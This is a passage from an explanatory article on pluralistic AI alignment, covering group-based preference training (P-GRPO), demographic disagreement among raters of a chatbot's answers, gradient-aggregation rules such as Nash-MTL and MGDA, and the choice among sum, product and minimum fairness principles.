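| GRPO, standardised by group within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO improved accuracy more than it improved equality. Its gains disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to groups at random, so the method depends on finding meaningful groups. The researchers warn that users near the edge of a group may get worse results, and recommend letting users see and change their assigned group.

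### Whose ratings, and what counts as better?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025, published at the AAAI conference in 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of a chatbot's answers to prompts involving gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Raters disagreed about the same answer in about 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

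The researchers then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on Black participants'. These differences may arise because raters who are more easily satisfied give training less to correct.

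How disagreement was handled mattered more. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with every individual rating kept, by 0.229 with ratings averaged, by 0.158 with majority voting, and by 0.039 with only unanimous ratings kept. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so in this experiment the smaller reductions came from discarding minority ratings altogether.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more views makes models safer. But GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so the improvement is measured by GPT-4o-mini's standard of toxicity. The study didn't test whether each group preferred the model trained on everyone's ratings. A group that saw little toxicity in the original answers might find the new ones too cautious.

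### What the developer still has to decide

Changing the list of parties can change a gradient rule's update. When nine parties share gA and one has gB, Nash-MTL's update turns from 67.5 to about 50 degrees, closer to gA. One organisation could get the same effect by registering as nine parties. MGDA prevents this by ignoring duplicate gradients, but it therefore gives nine real people who share a gradient no more weight than one.

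A developer may not need to define groups at all. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a method that learns a collection of reward functions from everyone's comparisons. If 30% of people prefer the first of two answers, 30% of the reward functions should score that answer higher. A system could then offer several answers to a disputed question, or vary its answers in proportion to people's views. The developer would still have to choose whose comparisons to collect.

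The parties' claims also need a common measure. A reward model trained on comparisons predicts preferences using only the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes none of its predictions. Yet MaxMin-RLHF compares reward levels between groups to find the worst-off group, and adding 5 to one group's rewards could change the result. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so rules that use only gradients avoid this problem, but they also can't identify which party is already worse off.

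Even with an agreed list and measure, the developer needs a principle for choosing between outcomes. Suppose training could produce three models, with these levels of satisfaction for two parties.

| Model | Party A | Party B | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Second | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Choosing the highest sum selects the first model, the highest product the second, and the highest minimum the third. All three principles belong to one family of averages, the p-means, which give more weight to the worst off as p falls. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), notes that methods for combining groups' preferences depend strongly on which of these measures the developer chooses.

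Shapira and colleagues propose computing a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of these principles. People could then compare actual models before committing to a definition of fairness. The hospital might show the legal department and the patients' group several chatbots and ask which they could accept, though either could still answer dishonestly.
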